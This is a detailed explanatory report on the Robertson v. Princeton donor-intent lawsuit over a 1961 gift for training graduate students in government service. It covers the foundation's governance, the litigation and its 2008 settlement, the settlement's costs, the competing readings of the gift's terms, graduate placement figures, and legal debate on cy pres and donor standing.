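# Robertson v. Princeton as a precedent for institutions that depart from their founding purpose

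## The 1961 gift, the lawsuit and the settlement

*Robertson v. Princeton University* was a lawsuit over a $35 million gift that Marie Robertson, an heiress to the A&P supermarket fortune, made in 1961 to train graduate students at Princeton for government service. Her son William and other relatives sued the university in New Jersey in July 2002. The two sides settled in December 2008, about six weeks before the trial date, so no court decided whether Princeton had broken the terms of the gift. By then the two sides together had spent about $80 million on the case.

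The dispute was about donor intent, the purpose for which a donor gave money, as far as documents and conduct can establish it. Marie Robertson's gift was restricted, meaning Princeton could use it only for a stated purpose. The family accused the university of misusing that one endowment, not of abandoning its own founding purpose; Princeton was already two centuries old in 1961. The difference matters when applying the case to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and later moved away from that form, because the argument there concerns the purpose of the whole organization.

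### The foundation and its board

Marie's husband, Charles Robertson, graduated from Princeton in 1926. The couple made their gift through a separate corporation, the Robertson Foundation, which they created and endowed with 700,000 shares of A&P stock, according to Capital Research Center's *The Robertson Foundation Case* (2006), an account sympathetic to the family. The foundation's founding document, its certificate of incorporation, committed the money to a graduate school within Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School that would prepare students for government careers, particularly in federal agencies concerned with international affairs. The gift was the largest Princeton had received. The Robertsons gave it anonymously, and the family publicly acknowledged it only in 1973, after Marie's death.

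The foundation was legally a supporting organization, a US charity that exists to fund another charity. In the type used here, the funded charity controls the board. According to Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement*, federal tax law requires that control and forbids the donor's family to hold it. The Robertsons had to give up control of the money in exchange for favorable tax treatment of their gift, so Princeton appointed four of the seven trustees and the family appointed three.

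Princeton also had a practical reason to insist on a majority. Its president in 1961, Robert Goheen, told the Internal Revenue Service that no university could make so many permanent faculty appointments without assured funding and control of policy, and that Princeton's trustees would otherwise have refused the gift. As Princeton noted in its public answers to the suit, Charles Robertson confirmed to the agency in 1970 that the university controlled the foundation with the donors' agreement. But in 1979 he wrote to his son that he had wanted an entity separate from Princeton because the money needed "family and independent guidance". Both statements fit the structure he had accepted, in which the family could watch and object but could not outvote the university.

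The foundation reimbursed Princeton at the end of each year for its spending on the graduate program, rather than making grants in the usual sense. If the foundation dissolved, its assets were to go to Princeton for the same program. According to Capital Research Center's summary of the certificate, dissolution required the founders' written permission while they lived, then the consent of three of their children for fourteen years, and after that a unanimous vote of the trustees. The family's three trustees, who were a minority on every other matter, could therefore veto closing the foundation.

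Charles Robertson chaired the board for about 20 years. After he died in 1981, Princeton's president became chair. Most votes remained unanimous, and no open dispute arose for two more decades.

### From an investment quarrel to a challenge to decades of spending

The two sides fell out over who should invest the money. A committee of three volunteers, including William Robertson, had long overseen the portfolio, which Capital Research Center put at $550 million in 2001. The other two members, John Beck and Jay Sherrerd, thought the sum had grown too large for volunteers to manage. They proposed hiring the Princeton University Investment Company (PRINCO), which manages the university's own endowment. William Robertson opposed both hiring professional managers and choosing PRINCO. His father had written in 1979 that he was against "either commingling or University control over the portfolio".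 Princeton replied that two funds with the same manager were still separate, according to The Daily Princetonian's *University gains control over Robertson endowment in settlement* (2008).

The 2002 decision to change investment strategy produced the first contested vote in the board's history. William Robertson also complained that Princeton had spent $22 million of foundation money on two campus buildings without the board's authorization. He later said that an early effort at accommodation would have resolved both complaints "in a heartbeat". Shirley Tilghman, then Princeton's president, disagreed. She told Ollwerther, in *Robertson lawsuit settled*, that only keeping the volunteer committee would have averted a suit, and that doing so would have exposed the university to a charge of fiscal irresponsibility.

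The family sued on July 17, 2002. The plaintiffs were William Robertson, his sisters Katherine Ernst and Anne Meier, and Robert Halligan, a relative by marriage; The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Bitter End* (2009) lists all four. Princeton contested their standing, the legal right to bring the claim. Ordinarily the state attorney general polices the use of donated money on the public's behalf, and a donor's children have no automatic right to do so. Princeton argued that only trustees of the foundation could sue, which would have excluded the sisters but not William Robertson or Halligan. Unlike most heirs, the two men sat on the board of the charity whose money was at issue. Judge Neil Shuster declined to end the case.

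The claims grew as the plaintiffs obtained Princeton's internal papers. In February 2003 they added claims that the university had withheld current financial information from the foundation's board and billed the foundation for excessive overhead. In July 2004 they alleged that Princeton had misspent at least $100 million of the foundation's money and made a practice of ignoring other donors' wishes too, and they asked for punitive damages. *Amended lawsuit claims university diverted $100 million*, a local report, records William Robertson telling a press conference in Trenton that his parents had given their money to the Robertson Foundation and not to Princeton. Much of the case depended on whether he was right. A court might conceivably detach the foundation from a university that had failed it if the foundation was the true recipient, but not if it was only a channel to Princeton, as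 the 1961 and 1970 statements to the tax authorities suggest.

The family wanted to separate the foundation from Princeton and planned to take the fund to another university. It asked the court to change the foundation's charter so that the family would appoint every trustee, and to make Princeton restore misused money with interest. According to Lederman's *Unsettling Settlement Over "Donor Intent"* (2008), the family also sought up to $600 million in damages on top of the endowment.

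Under the doctrine of cy pres, a court can redirect charitable assets to a similar purpose when the original one has become impossible or impracticable. The Robertsons, however, argued that training people for government was entirely possible and that Princeton had not done it. They therefore wanted to keep the purpose and replace the institution, even though the certificate named Princeton as the place for that training.

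### Six years of preparation

The case went through three judges and never reached trial. In March 2007 Princeton repaid the foundation $782,375 for a program supporting doctoral students in other departments, which it admitted it had not properly disclosed to the foundation's board. That October Judge Shuster issued 335 pages of pretrial rulings that gave each side modest gains and left the largest issues open. He retired in March 2008. His successor, Maria Sypek, moved the trial from October 2008 to January 20, 2009, and John Fratto, a retired judge, returned to conduct it. Fratto planned to decide liability first and consider damages only if he found the defendants liable.

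Princeton said that it had produced almost half a million pages of documents, and that the parties had taken more than 80 depositions and listed 124 trial witnesses. The university had bought a building near Route 1 and begun fitting it out for 30 lawyers. Its lawyers expected a trial to last six to nine months and estimated that the trial and appeals would cost each side at least another $20 million.

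The family had paid its lawyers through the Banbury Fund, a private charitable foundation it controlled, and the fund's assets fell from about $50 million to less than $20 million during the litigation. Princeton considered the legal payments an improper use of charitable money. Tilghman thought the 2008 market crash had pushed the family to settle. The family's lawyer, Ron Malone, played down the effect of the crash but conceded that the cost of litigation was a greater burden for the family than for the university. William Robertson told The Daily Princetonian that it was "a little far-fetched" to expect a New Jersey judge to take hundreds of millions of dollars from Princeton.

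Talks resumed on October 22, 2008, through a law firm that had previously represented the family. The parties signed the agreement on December 9 and announced it the next day, and Sypek approved it on December 12. According to Princeton's general counsel, all of the family's earlier demands had been at least seven times the final terms. If those terms are valued at $90 million, the earlier demands would have been at least $630 million, close to the whole endowment.

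### The terms

Under the agreement described in Princeton University's *Settlement retains Princeton's control, use of Robertson funds*, the Robertson Foundation would dissolve and its assets would pass to a fund under Princeton's sole control. That fund would support the same graduate program and have the same purpose as the old foundation, "as understood and interpreted by Princeton", so the family would no longer have a say over the money. The Banbury Fund would recover $40 million of legal fees, and a new foundation chosen by the family would receive $50 million plus interest to prepare students for government service.

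| Year | Legal fees, to the Banbury Fund | Principal, to the new foundation |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $20 million | – |
| 2010 | $10 million | – |
| 2011 | $10 million | – |
| 2012–2016 | – | $5 million a year |
| 2017 | – | $10 million |
| 2018 | – | $15 million |
| Total | $40 million | $50 million |

The settlement dissolved the foundation, an outcome Princeton could hardly have won in court. Tilghman had come to believe that the foundation's structure was holding the school back, and that even complete victory at trial would have left it in place. She said a settlement was the only way to dissolve it. Princeton's provost had raised the idea in 1973, writing to the president at the time that it would be good, in the very long run, to dissolve the foundation and give its funds to the university for the same purposes.

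### What the settlement cost, and who paid

The settlement total is given as either $90 million or $100 million, depending on whether interest is included. *Princeton and Robertson Family Settle Donor-Intent Dispute* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2008) reports $90 million, which consists of $40 million in fees and $50 million in principal. Malone's total of $100 million includes interest, which he put at $11 million. Ollwerther put the interest at just over $10 million.

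Later tax filings, as reported in ProPublica's *Robertson Foundation For Government Inc*, show that the new foundation received $59.4 million in contributions from 2011 to 2018. The yearly amounts match the agreed principal plus 3.25% interest on whatever Princeton still owed. In 2011, before any principal fell due, the foundation received $1,625,000, exactly 3.25% of $50 million. Interest over those eight years comes to $9.4 million. Another $1,625,000 in 2010, a year for which ProPublica has no extracted figures, would bring the interest to $11.05 million, matching Malone's figure.

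These payments came out of the disputed endowment, as did Princeton's own legal costs beyond the $16 million that its insurer had paid. Ollwerther put that excess at $25 million. Thomas Kean, a former governor of New Jersey and the only trustee who was not a party to the suit, decided on the foundation's behalf that it should pay the excess. The total charge was about $125 million ($40 million, $50 million, roughly $10 million of interest and $25 million), and slightly more than half of it covered legal bills. None of the $125 million came from the university's general funds, and the loss fell on the graduate program that Marie Robertson had meant to support.

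The settlement's share of the endowment depends on the date of the valuation. The endowment was worth $561 million when PRINCO took over in January 2004 and just over $900 million on June 30, 2008. Markets then fell, and in December 2008 the family put the value at roughly $600 million. Princeton replied that this was too low by well over $100 million, and Ollwerther reported an assumed value of at least $700 million. A payment of $100 million is 11% of the June figure, 14% of $700 million and 17% of the family's estimate. The full $125 million is about 18% of $700 million, although Princeton had ten years to pay most of it.

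Legal costs came to about $81 million ($40 million for the family and $41 million for Princeton). Consumer prices rose about sevenfold between 1961 and 2008, so the original gift was worth some $250 million in 2008 dollars, and the legal costs equaled about a third of it. Before adjusting for inflation, they were 2.3 times the gift.

Tilghman defended the settlement in a letter to alumni in the Princeton Alumni Weekly. Even if Princeton won, she wrote, the court could have ordered the foundation to reimburse the family's fees, so most of the $40 million was at risk either way. Continuing the case would have cost the two sides another $40 million combined, while the settlement provided $50 million for the new foundation. On those assumptions, settling cost little more than fighting and removed the risk of losing everything.

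### The Robertson Foundation for Government

The family's new foundation, the Robertson Foundation for Government, has funded master's students since 2010. Its partner schools for the 2024 and 2025 classes were at Syracuse, Texas A&M, Maryland and the University of California, San Diego. The foundation gave fellows in those classes tuition and a stipend, and in return required them to work for the federal government for at least three of their first seven years after graduating. By its own count in *Globally Engaged Talent for the Federal Workforce*, the foundation had close to 200 alumni, more than 75% of them in federal jobs. Because of the work requirement, that rate is a poor benchmark for a school that admits students without one. CISSM's *Meet the Class of 2026 Robertson Fellows* introduces three new recipients at the University of Maryland.

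The foundation's assets fell from $56.7 million at the end of 2019 to $27.5 million a year later, and were $22.8 million at the end of 2024. The drop in 2020 reflects grants of $28.9 million, according to Granted AI's *Robertson Foundation For Government Inc*, a profile compiled from tax filings. The largest grant, $13.9 million for "general support", went to the Charles and Marie Robertson Foundation, whose directors include Katherine Ernst, according to ProPublica's *Charles And Marie Robertson Foundation*. A second family foundation, with Anne Meier on its board, probably received a similar amount. Its revenue that year was $14.9 million, according to ProPublica's *The Meier And Linnartz Family Foundation*.

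Princeton had described the $50 million as restricted to preparing students for government careers. It is unclear whether that restriction still applied after the transfers. Granted AI lists a children's health charity and a charter school among the recipients of the Charles and Marie Robertson Foundation's own grants. The foundation already held $10 million before 2020, so those grants may not have come from settlement money.

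The purpose of the Robertson Foundation for Government has also shifted. Its earlier *Mission* centered on talent for the federal workforce. The board adopted a broader plan in November 2025, after deep cuts to US foreign aid and the State Department. The foundation's *Strategic Plan 2026–2029* (2026) counts work at nonprofits, think tanks, universities and state and local governments as global public service. During the lawsuit, Princeton argued that graduates working for nonprofits were in public service, and the family answered that only federal careers fulfilled the gift's purpose.

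## What the family, Princeton and outside observers say the case shows

The case ended without a verdict, and both sides kept arguing over it after December 2008, joined by consultants, lawyers and scholars. The family's supporters hold that the suit proved a charity is accountable for following the purpose of a gift. Princeton holds that the heirs, not the university, attacked the donor's wishes. A less unified group of critics thinks a family lawsuit was a bad way to police a charity, whoever was right about the money.

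### The family's view: a stated purpose binds

On the day of the settlement, William Robertson called it a message to nonprofits everywhere that donors expect them to honor the terms of designated gifts "or suffer the consequences", The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. His lawyer, Ronald Malone, had declared victory more than a year earlier, when Judge Shuster sent the main claims to trial. Malone said the rulings showed that the law holds even the mightiest university to the purpose of a gift, according to a news story republished by the American Council of Trustees and Alumni (ACTA), which sides with donors in such disputes.

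Neal Freeman, who had helped run the family's legal and publicity campaigns, gave the fullest statement of this view in *The Robertson v. Princeton Case* (2009), a paper for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. He based his argument on trust. If a donor pays for a biology lab and the recipient builds a hockey rink, he wrote, the recipient has done wrong, and politics has nothing to do with it. He argued that donors who cannot rely on such promises will give less, and that government will take over the work charities now do. Freeman also thought that a professional school is responsible for where its graduates work. If Harvard's medical students began drifting into architecture with the dean's quiet encouragement, he argued, donors would have cause for alarm and the board would have a duty to step in.

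Doug White, a fundraising consultant who taught at Columbia University, wrote a book about the case, *Abusing Donor Intent* (2014). He faulted Princeton mainly for how it looked after the gift over the decades. *Hard Lessons From Princeton's $900-Million Donor-Intent Lawsuit* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2014) reports his complaint that the Wilson School's application form did not even ask whether applicants wanted to work for the government. He also said that when few graduates took federal jobs, Princeton could have brought the figures to the foundation's board and asked what to do. These complaints are stronger than one about graduates' careers, because Princeton controlled its admissions and how open it was with the foundation.

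White's book warrants some caution. William Robertson suggested the project and paid White for two months while White decided whether to take it on, and the book does not disclose the payments, according to Inside Higher Ed. White said that Robertson had no editorial control and that he himself had first sided with Princeton. He also interviewed the university's lawyers. His figure for improper spending, $217 million, comes from PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accounting firm the family hired. Freeman, citing the same firm, put the sum at more than $100 million.

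This camp's practical advice is more cautious than its claims of victory. In *Tiger's Intent*, a column in its magazine, the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, drew three lessons from the case. It advised donors to write down the purpose of a gift, as the Robertsons did, because their heirs could not have taken the case so far without that record. It also advised them to be wary of perpetual gifts, because a university's outlook can change completely in a generation, and to consider an intermediary that can stop paying if the recipient departs from the purpose. It said that a supporting organization controlled by the recipient usually will not stop paying. The Roundtable's later *Donor Intent Watch* suggests an exit clause that would send the money to another charity, but warns that even this may fail.

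Others who sympathized with the family would limit the gift itself. James Piereson, president of the William E. Simon Foundation, argued in a comment published with Freeman's paper that the Robertsons should have pledged money for at most fifteen or twenty years and released the later payments only if Princeton performed. In a story on ACTA's site, William Robertson said he would not again give everything to one university or give up control, and that he would look harder for performance measures. Donors would have less need of such precautions if the case had shown that a written purpose is enforceable.

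### A bill to let donors sue

The Roundtable has also tried to change the law with a model bill that gives donors standing to sue a charity that violates a written endowment agreement. Kansas enacted a version in 2023, Georgia and Kentucky in 2024, and Montana in April 2025. *Montana Allows Donor Standing for Endowment Violations* (2025), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, counts Iowa as a fifth state because it gave donors standing in 2008 when it adopted a uniform law on endowments. North Carolina has a narrower provision in its trust code. No state joined them in 2026. Bills in Florida, Oklahoma and South Carolina failed, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Donor Privacy and Donor Intent Across the Country*. Florida's cleared three committees unanimously before the session ran out.

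Under Montana's act, the new right is limited. A donor has three years from discovering a violation to file a complaint. If the donor has died, an executor, a surviving spouse or a person named in the agreement can sue instead, subject to conditions. The court cannot return the money to the donor or the estate, and any remedy must fit the charitable purpose in the agreement. The charity can also ask a court to interpret the agreement before a dispute grows. If it cannot fulfill a term, it must offer the donor's side a close alternative and wait 90 days.

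The act would not have helped the Robertson children. It applies only to agreements made since 1975, and it doesn't give people the right to sue just for being a donor's children.

### What the settlement can prove

Robert Durkee, Princeton's vice president and secretary, agreed with the family in *Princeton on donor intent* (2007) that of course a charity must keep the commitments it makes in accepting a gift. The two sides disagreed about what Princeton had promised, and the settlement, in which Princeton admitted no wrongdoing, did not resolve that question. Sheldon Steinbach, a Washington lawyer, told Lederman that the case had ended with "minute implications for the charitable community".

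Freeman took the size of the payment as an implicit admission, arguing that no one pays $100 million to avoid $10 million in legal fees. But Princeton estimated the remaining costs at $20 million and also risked having to cover the family's fees, so even a defendant confident of winning might have settled.

Martin Morse Wooster, a historian who followed the suit closely, thought the family's accounting evidence was strong but called the complaint about graduates' careers the weakest part of its case. In his comment on Freeman's paper, he noted that at least one student took the degree and became a professional oboist, which he did not consider Princeton's fault. The Philanthropy Roundtable's reviewer of White's book firmly supported the family but agreed that no university can guarantee what its graduates will do.

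### Princeton's view: the heirs tried to undo the gift

Durkee argued that the family's lawsuit went against the donor's intent. In Princeton University's *Princeton U. Expounds on Lawsuit's Lessons* (2009), he wrote that Marie Robertson had decided that the money would support the graduate program of the Wilson School and that Princeton would control it. Her son William asked a court to overturn both decisions. Durkee added that William had served on the foundation's board since 1974, attended every meeting, often praised the school and never cast a dissenting vote until the year he sued. In his 2007 article, Durkee asked whether a court should now review, item by item, four decades of spending that this same board had overseen.

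On this reading, the purpose never changed, even though government service did. The gift was for a program in which students may prepare for government service "whatever form that service may take". Princeton's lawyers stressed the word "may" in the foundation's certificate, which describes a school where students may prepare for government careers but does not oblige them to enter one.

The university also argued that it could not run a good school without freedom to make academic decisions. Shirley Tilghman wrote in *Why the University settled* (2008) that the most important reason to settle was control of the funds, which the agreement resolved "fully in Princeton's favor". Joseph Nye, a former dean of Harvard's Kennedy School and a witness for Princeton, warned that a school would be less creative if heirs could micromanage it a generation after the gift.

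Iris Goodwin, a law professor at the University of Tennessee who took no side on the terms of the gift, explained why this worry had substance. In *Ask Not What Your Charity Can Do for You*, a 2009 article in the *Arizona Law Review*, she observed that Charles Robertson's habit of judging the school by its graduates' jobs had consequences for the curriculum and faculty appointments, which universities guard as matters of academic freedom. Princeton had chosen to teach international affairs through several disciplines, with professors who also belonged to other departments. Its defenders could say that the subject required such breadth, but Goodwin added that the arrangement was also convenient, because it let the university pay professors in those departments partly or wholly from Robertson money.

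Durkee advised universities to think carefully before accepting money through a supporting organization, because the structure gives a family standing to sue that donors of restricted gifts ordinarily lack. The Roundtable advises donors against the same structure because it leaves the family too weak. Both concerns apply to the Robertson Foundation, where the family's minority of seats allowed it to sue but never to win a vote.

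The main answer to Princeton is that control of a gift does not include the power to change its purpose. Goodwin explained that the certificate limited both what the foundation's trustees could pay for and what Princeton could do with the money once it arrived. The four trustees Princeton appointed therefore had a duty to check the university's spending, and the family alleged that these trustees' loyalty to Princeton had kept them from doing so. The donor's decision to give Princeton control does not settle that allegation.

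Charles Robertson had complained to Princeton before his children sued. Pablo Eisenberg, a senior fellow at Georgetown who thought the suit a waste, wrote in his comment on Freeman's paper that Charles and Marie Robertson never complained about the use of their money, but letters from the court file contradict him. In 1963 Charles told Princeton of his "acute disappointment" at how few graduates were entering federal service, and in 1972 he wrote to its president that "the University simply must live up to its word". The letters are good evidence of what he wanted, but he also voted repeatedly with Princeton's trustees to expand the program, which is good evidence of what he was prepared to accept.

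### The case against private suits

Some critics thought the lawsuit was a poor remedy, whatever Princeton had done. Jack Siegel, a consultant on charity governance, complained that the case had cost so much without producing even a ruling on when donors may sue. In remarks reprinted with Freeman's paper, he argued that a gift belongs to the charity once the donor has made it, and that the attorney general can act if the charity ignores a restriction. Heirs can report a problem to the attorney general, and Siegel saw no reason to give them any further role.

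Siegel wanted gift agreements to require private dispute resolution, with a deadline and a cap on each side's spending. He also wanted legislatures to specify who may sue and how the attorney general must respond to complaints. He suggested discouraging restrictions by letting donors deduct all of an unrestricted gift but only half of a restricted one. He thought people in their eighties cannot predict what the world will need decades after they die.

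Even the Roundtable accepts that such litigation costs too much for most donor families. The Robertsons could afford it because they controlled the Banbury Fund, and Durkee complained that an opponent who risks none of his own money has little reason to stop. But Princeton's insurer and the Robertson Foundation paid most of the university's costs, so his objection applies to Princeton too.

Critics also doubt that heirs represent the public. The Robertsons asked for the power to appoint every trustee, and Siegel thought their new foundation would spend its $50 million on much the same things as Princeton would have. In 2020, that foundation made large transfers to charities run by family members. The transfers lend some support to the critics' doubt, but they came long after the suit and do not show why the family sued.

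Supporters of the suit reply that no one else was going to act. Siegel himself called the New Jersey attorney general "missing in action". Princeton also changed during the case. In 2006, with the unanimous backing of the foundation's board, it started Scholars in the Nation's Service, a program that combines graduate study with two years in a federal job. It also set up an Office of Stewardship to match campus spending to donors' terms. Freeman, who was eager to credit the family, left open whether Princeton's return toward the original mission came from conviction or a wish to look good at trial. Wooster suspected that the stewardship office would consist of fundraisers with new titles.

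### Attorneys general, donors and the trouble with cy pres

Legal scholars were debating who should enforce restricted gifts before the Robertson case ended. Goodwin (2005), in *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts*, defended the attorney general's role. Goodwin argued that restrictions last forever, and that an attorney general can use discretion to quietly let some of them lapse, leaving the charity free to respond to change. In this view, giving donors a right to sue would take that freedom away.

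Evelyn Brody, a law professor at Chicago-Kent, took a middle position in *From the Dead Hand to the Living Dead* (2007), pointing to draft principles she was preparing for the American Law Institute. These dealt with notice to the attorney general, set time limits on private suits but not on the state's, and narrowed the remedies so that a suit would not ruin the charity. Legislatures have since moved toward favoring donors, but without a common plan. According to McLaughlin's *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts in the 21st Century*, the same gift can now fall under different rules for arbitrary reasons.

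By 2009 Goodwin was more critical of weak enforcement. Her *Arizona Law Review* article begins with the limits of cy pres, which lets a court redirect a gift whose purpose has become "impracticable". Judges read that word as close to "impossible", so a purpose that is merely dated does not qualify. In 1986 a California court refused to let the trustees of the Buck Trust, a fund for the needy of Marin County, spend its money elsewhere, although the fund had grown enormously and the county was among the richest in the country. Goodwin thought Princeton would also have failed, because careers in government are still possible even if they are unpopular. Even if it had met that test, Princeton would also have had to show that the Robertsons had a charitable aim broader than this one program, or the money could have gone back to the family.

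A charity with an outdated restriction can therefore go to court and probably lose, or ignore the restriction and gamble that an overworked attorney general will not notice. Goodwin calls the second course "self-help" and thinks the law practically encourages it. Her argument is about restricted gifts, which remain subject to the stricter law of trusts even when a charitable corporation holds them. In most states, the corporation's directors can change its own purposes if its charter permits, so Princeton could have changed its mission more easily than the purpose of this endowment.

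Reformers have long looked for a looser test than impossibility, and Goodwin argues that they will not find one. She borrows the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between the "right", meaning the justice and equal rights that government must uphold, and the "good", meaning people's views of what is worth pursuing, on which a liberal government should stay neutral. On this view, courts can strike out a racial restriction because it offends the right, but they have no neutral ground for ruling that a once-admired cause is no longer worth funding. John Lewis, the Wilson School's dean in 1972, privately urged Princeton to resist a "blind commitment to nation-state parochialism", while Charles Robertson thought the gift's whole purpose was service to the American government. A judge who declared that purpose out of date would have been choosing between two views of the good.

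Goodwin therefore proposes a procedure instead of a test:

1. For a first "Program Period" of about fifteen years, the charity follows the strict terms of the gift.
2. A review of six months to a year follows. The charity may announce a looser interpretation for the next period, but only if its own records show that it tried in good faith and could not meaningfully achieve the goal. More pressing needs elsewhere do not count, and the new reading must depart from the old one as little as possible.
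3. During the review, anyone with standing may challenge the charity's past conduct or its new interpretation. Goodwin would widen standing, but she confines these suits to the review so that the charity can work undisturbed in between.
4. If the charity cannot show good faith, the gift passes to another charity.

Under these rules, she argues, Princeton would have read the terms more carefully before accepting the money and would have built a program focused on federal service. When interest in government jobs fell after the 1960s, the program's enrollment and placement figures could have justified broadening it, and it might then also have prepared graduates for private firms that did outsourced government work.

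Counting from 1961, the first fifteen-year review would have come in 1976, when Charles Robertson had the first of several strokes, so it might have been too late for him to explain what he and his wife had meant. To prove that few students wanted the program, Princeton would also have had to keep running it through the Vietnam and Watergate years. Still, the scheme would have brought the disagreement into the open a quarter of a century before the lawsuit. It would also have given Princeton a lawful way to adapt, which cy pres did not.

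### Where the readings part

The family, Princeton and outside observers disagree about whether the purpose required a school where students could prepare for government or one that made a serious effort to send them there. They also disagree about who may enforce a purpose after the donor's death, when the attorney general often does not take part and the heirs may have aims of their own. They differ on how far a court should defer to a board when the institution receiving the money appoints most of its members, and on what remedy fits a breach. Repayment would leave Princeton in charge of the fund, while moving the money elsewhere would override Marie Robertson's choice of Princeton.

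## Whether Princeton broke the terms, and what the court decided

Article 3 of the Robertson Foundation's certificate of incorporation limited what the money could pay for, so any breach has to be measured against its wording. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Interpretations of Robertson Gift Agreement Differ* (2007) reproduces it. The article opens with an objective, to strengthen the US government and its ability "to defend and extend freedom throughout the world" by improving facilities for training people for government service. It then allows the foundation to pay Princeton for any or all of three uses:

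- (a) a graduate school within the Woodrow Wilson School where people committed to serving the public "may prepare themselves for careers in government service", above all for federal work in international affairs
- (b) scholarships and fellowships for that school's students
- (c) "collateral and auxiliary services, plans and programs" that further the same purpose, such as internships

### Two readings of article 3

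The family read the three uses in light of the objective. They argued that the school existed to supply the government with officials, so it had failed if it supplied few. Charles and Marie Robertson made this point in a 1962 letter to the directors of the Banbury Fund, which Capital Research Center quotes. If substantial numbers of graduates did not enter government service, or did not stay in it, they wrote, "the basic purpose of the School is not being achieved", however excellent the training. The letter is strong evidence of what the donors wanted, but weaker evidence of what Princeton accepted, because it came a year after the certificate and went to the family's foundation.

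Princeton read article 3 as a description of a school. McDonough, Sciarra and Albano, members of Princeton's legal team, argued in *Donors, Heirs, Desires and Academic Freedom* (2007) that the certificate supports the entire graduate program, not only vocational training for foreign service officers. Princeton University's *Excerpts from Princeton’s March 13 filings* (2006) cites the catalogue for the expanded program's first year, which dates from the time of the gift and came from Charles Robertson's own files. The catalogue defined public affairs to include some work in journalism, private foundations, business and labor organizations. Princeton University's later account, *Implementing the Mission of the Robertson Foundation* (2003), is less useful as evidence. It describes preparing students for federal service "upon graduation or later in their careers", but the university wrote it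 almost a year after the family sued, and the foundation's board adopted it in 2005 by four votes to three.

The two sides also disagreed about how much the donors' letters should count. Princeton's lawyer, Douglas Eakeley, told the Chronicle in *Terms of Endowment* (2007) that the donors' intentions were irrelevant and that the case depended on what the certificate "authorized". He regarded the certificate as a negotiated contract in which the university's interests mattered as much as the donors'. The family treated the gift more like a charitable trust, in which property is legally tied to a stated charitable purpose and the donor's intent carries more weight.

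Article 3's wording favors Princeton on graduates' careers. It sets no placement target, and the "may" that Princeton's lawyers stressed leaves the choice of job to the student. The family has a stronger argument on spending. Use (c) covers auxiliary programs only if they further the training of people for government, so a research center needed some connection to that training.

### How many graduates entered government

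Princeton's most detailed count of graduates' jobs is in a statement to the court by Anne-Marie Slaughter, then the school's dean, which Princeton published. It covers graduates of the two-year master's in public affairs (MPA) from 1973 to 2005 who took jobs. Slaughter counted 66.7% of them as working in the "public sector", but she included nonprofit and international organizations, which employed 27.1%. Federal, state, local and foreign governments together hired 41.2%, and the federal government alone hired 24.9%.

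Stanley Katz, a Princeton professor, gave a higher total in The Daily Princetonian's *Setting the facts straight* (2007). He wrote that 72.5% of the 1973 to 2006 MPA graduates who took jobs went into the public and nonprofit sectors, but his figures for government (41.4%) and for nonprofit and international organizations (27.3%) add up to only 68.7%. The missing 3.8 points are close to the 3.6% whom Slaughter placed in academia, so his total may include academic jobs. Slaughter's components add up to slightly more than her total. The government figures in the two counts agree closely and are safer to use than either total.

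The family's side counted far fewer. William Robertson wrote in *Time to plug government's brain drain*, a 2005 newspaper column, that fewer than 200 of the 1,800 students who had passed through the program had pursued "relevant government employment". Edwin Feulner, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, claimed in *Princeton* (2003) that only nine of the 63 graduates of 2002 had entered government, but he gave no source. The closest support is William Robertson's estimate that the school "may have sent 10 graduates into government" in 2003, but this is a guess from the same side about a different year.

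| Count | Graduates covered | Entered government |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Robertson, 1963 | 17 MPA graduates of that year | 6 federal (35%) |
| School survey, 1970 | 229 MPA graduates of the previous ten years | 56 federal (24%) |
| Charles Robertson, 1972 | 47 MPA graduates | 10 federal (21%) |
| Feulner, 2003 | 63 graduates of 2002 | 9 (14%) |
| William Robertson, 2005 | 1,800 students since 1961 | Under 200 in "relevant" jobs (under 11%) |
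| Slaughter, 2006 | MPA graduates of 1973–2005 who took jobs | 24.9% federal, 41.2% any government |

Much of the gap comes from what each side counted. Princeton left out graduates who took no job, and it counted first jobs in any government. William Robertson started from every student in the program, including doctoral candidates, and counted only jobs he considered relevant. Feulner complained that Princeton reached its figure of 44% for public-sector jobs by including journalism, academia and nonprofits. According to the Yale Daily News, The Daily Princetonian had reported a range of 37% to 55% in public service for the preceding five years, which is consistent with Princeton's figure. The different counting methods could produce both 44% and nine out of 63 from the same class, without either side fabricating its figure.

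William Robertson's total does look low for federal jobs as a whole. According to a 2001 New York Times profile, summarized by Capital Research Center, 18% of the school's 2,463 working alumni worked for the federal government, or about 440 people at one time. Some of them may have studied there before the gift, and others may have come as mid-career students who already had federal jobs. Slaughter's breakdown does not separate federal jobs in international affairs, the careers that article 3 singles out, from other federal jobs, and William Robertson did not explain which jobs he left out.

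The older figures also weaken the claim that the school drifted. About a quarter of its MPA graduates worked for the federal government in 1970, and about a quarter of those who took jobs between 1973 and 2005 started in the federal government. The measures differ slightly, but they show no long decline. The school seems to have fallen short of Charles Robertson's hopes from the start.

Whether Princeton tried hard enough is a separate question. Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman, taught at Princeton and in 1993 called the curriculum "something of an intellectual hodgepodge", with little directed toward managing government. Goodwin recounts that in 2005 a review committee commissioned by Princeton and led by Robert Putnam of Harvard found the school "run mainly as an adjunct to other faculties". Neither Volcker nor the committee had a stake in the family's suit. Joseph Nye,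 Princeton's expert witness, answered that the school recruited and placed students at least as well as its peers, and that first jobs depend on many things no university controls.

The Presidential Management Fellows program, a main route into federal jobs, offers evidence for both sides. It had let only a tenth of each graduating class apply, and in 2004 Slaughter urged it to drop the limit. After it did, 30 students applied and 16 won places, up from eight under the old rule. A federal restriction had evidently kept the numbers down, but the result also suggests that more students would have chosen government if someone had got the limit removed earlier.

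### The $207 million claim

The family's case on spending relied on Michael McGuire, its accountant from PricewaterhouseCoopers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Judge Rules That High-Stakes Case Against Princeton U. Can Proceed* (2007) reports his finding that $207 million of the foundation's spending was unrelated to its mission and would have grown to more than $500 million if it had stayed invested. McGuire traced only $26 million of the foundation's $330 million in total spending to classroom instruction. Capital Research Center dates the $330 million to 1996–2003, but William Robertson described it as all spending since 1961, which fits better with payments of about $30 million in 2003.

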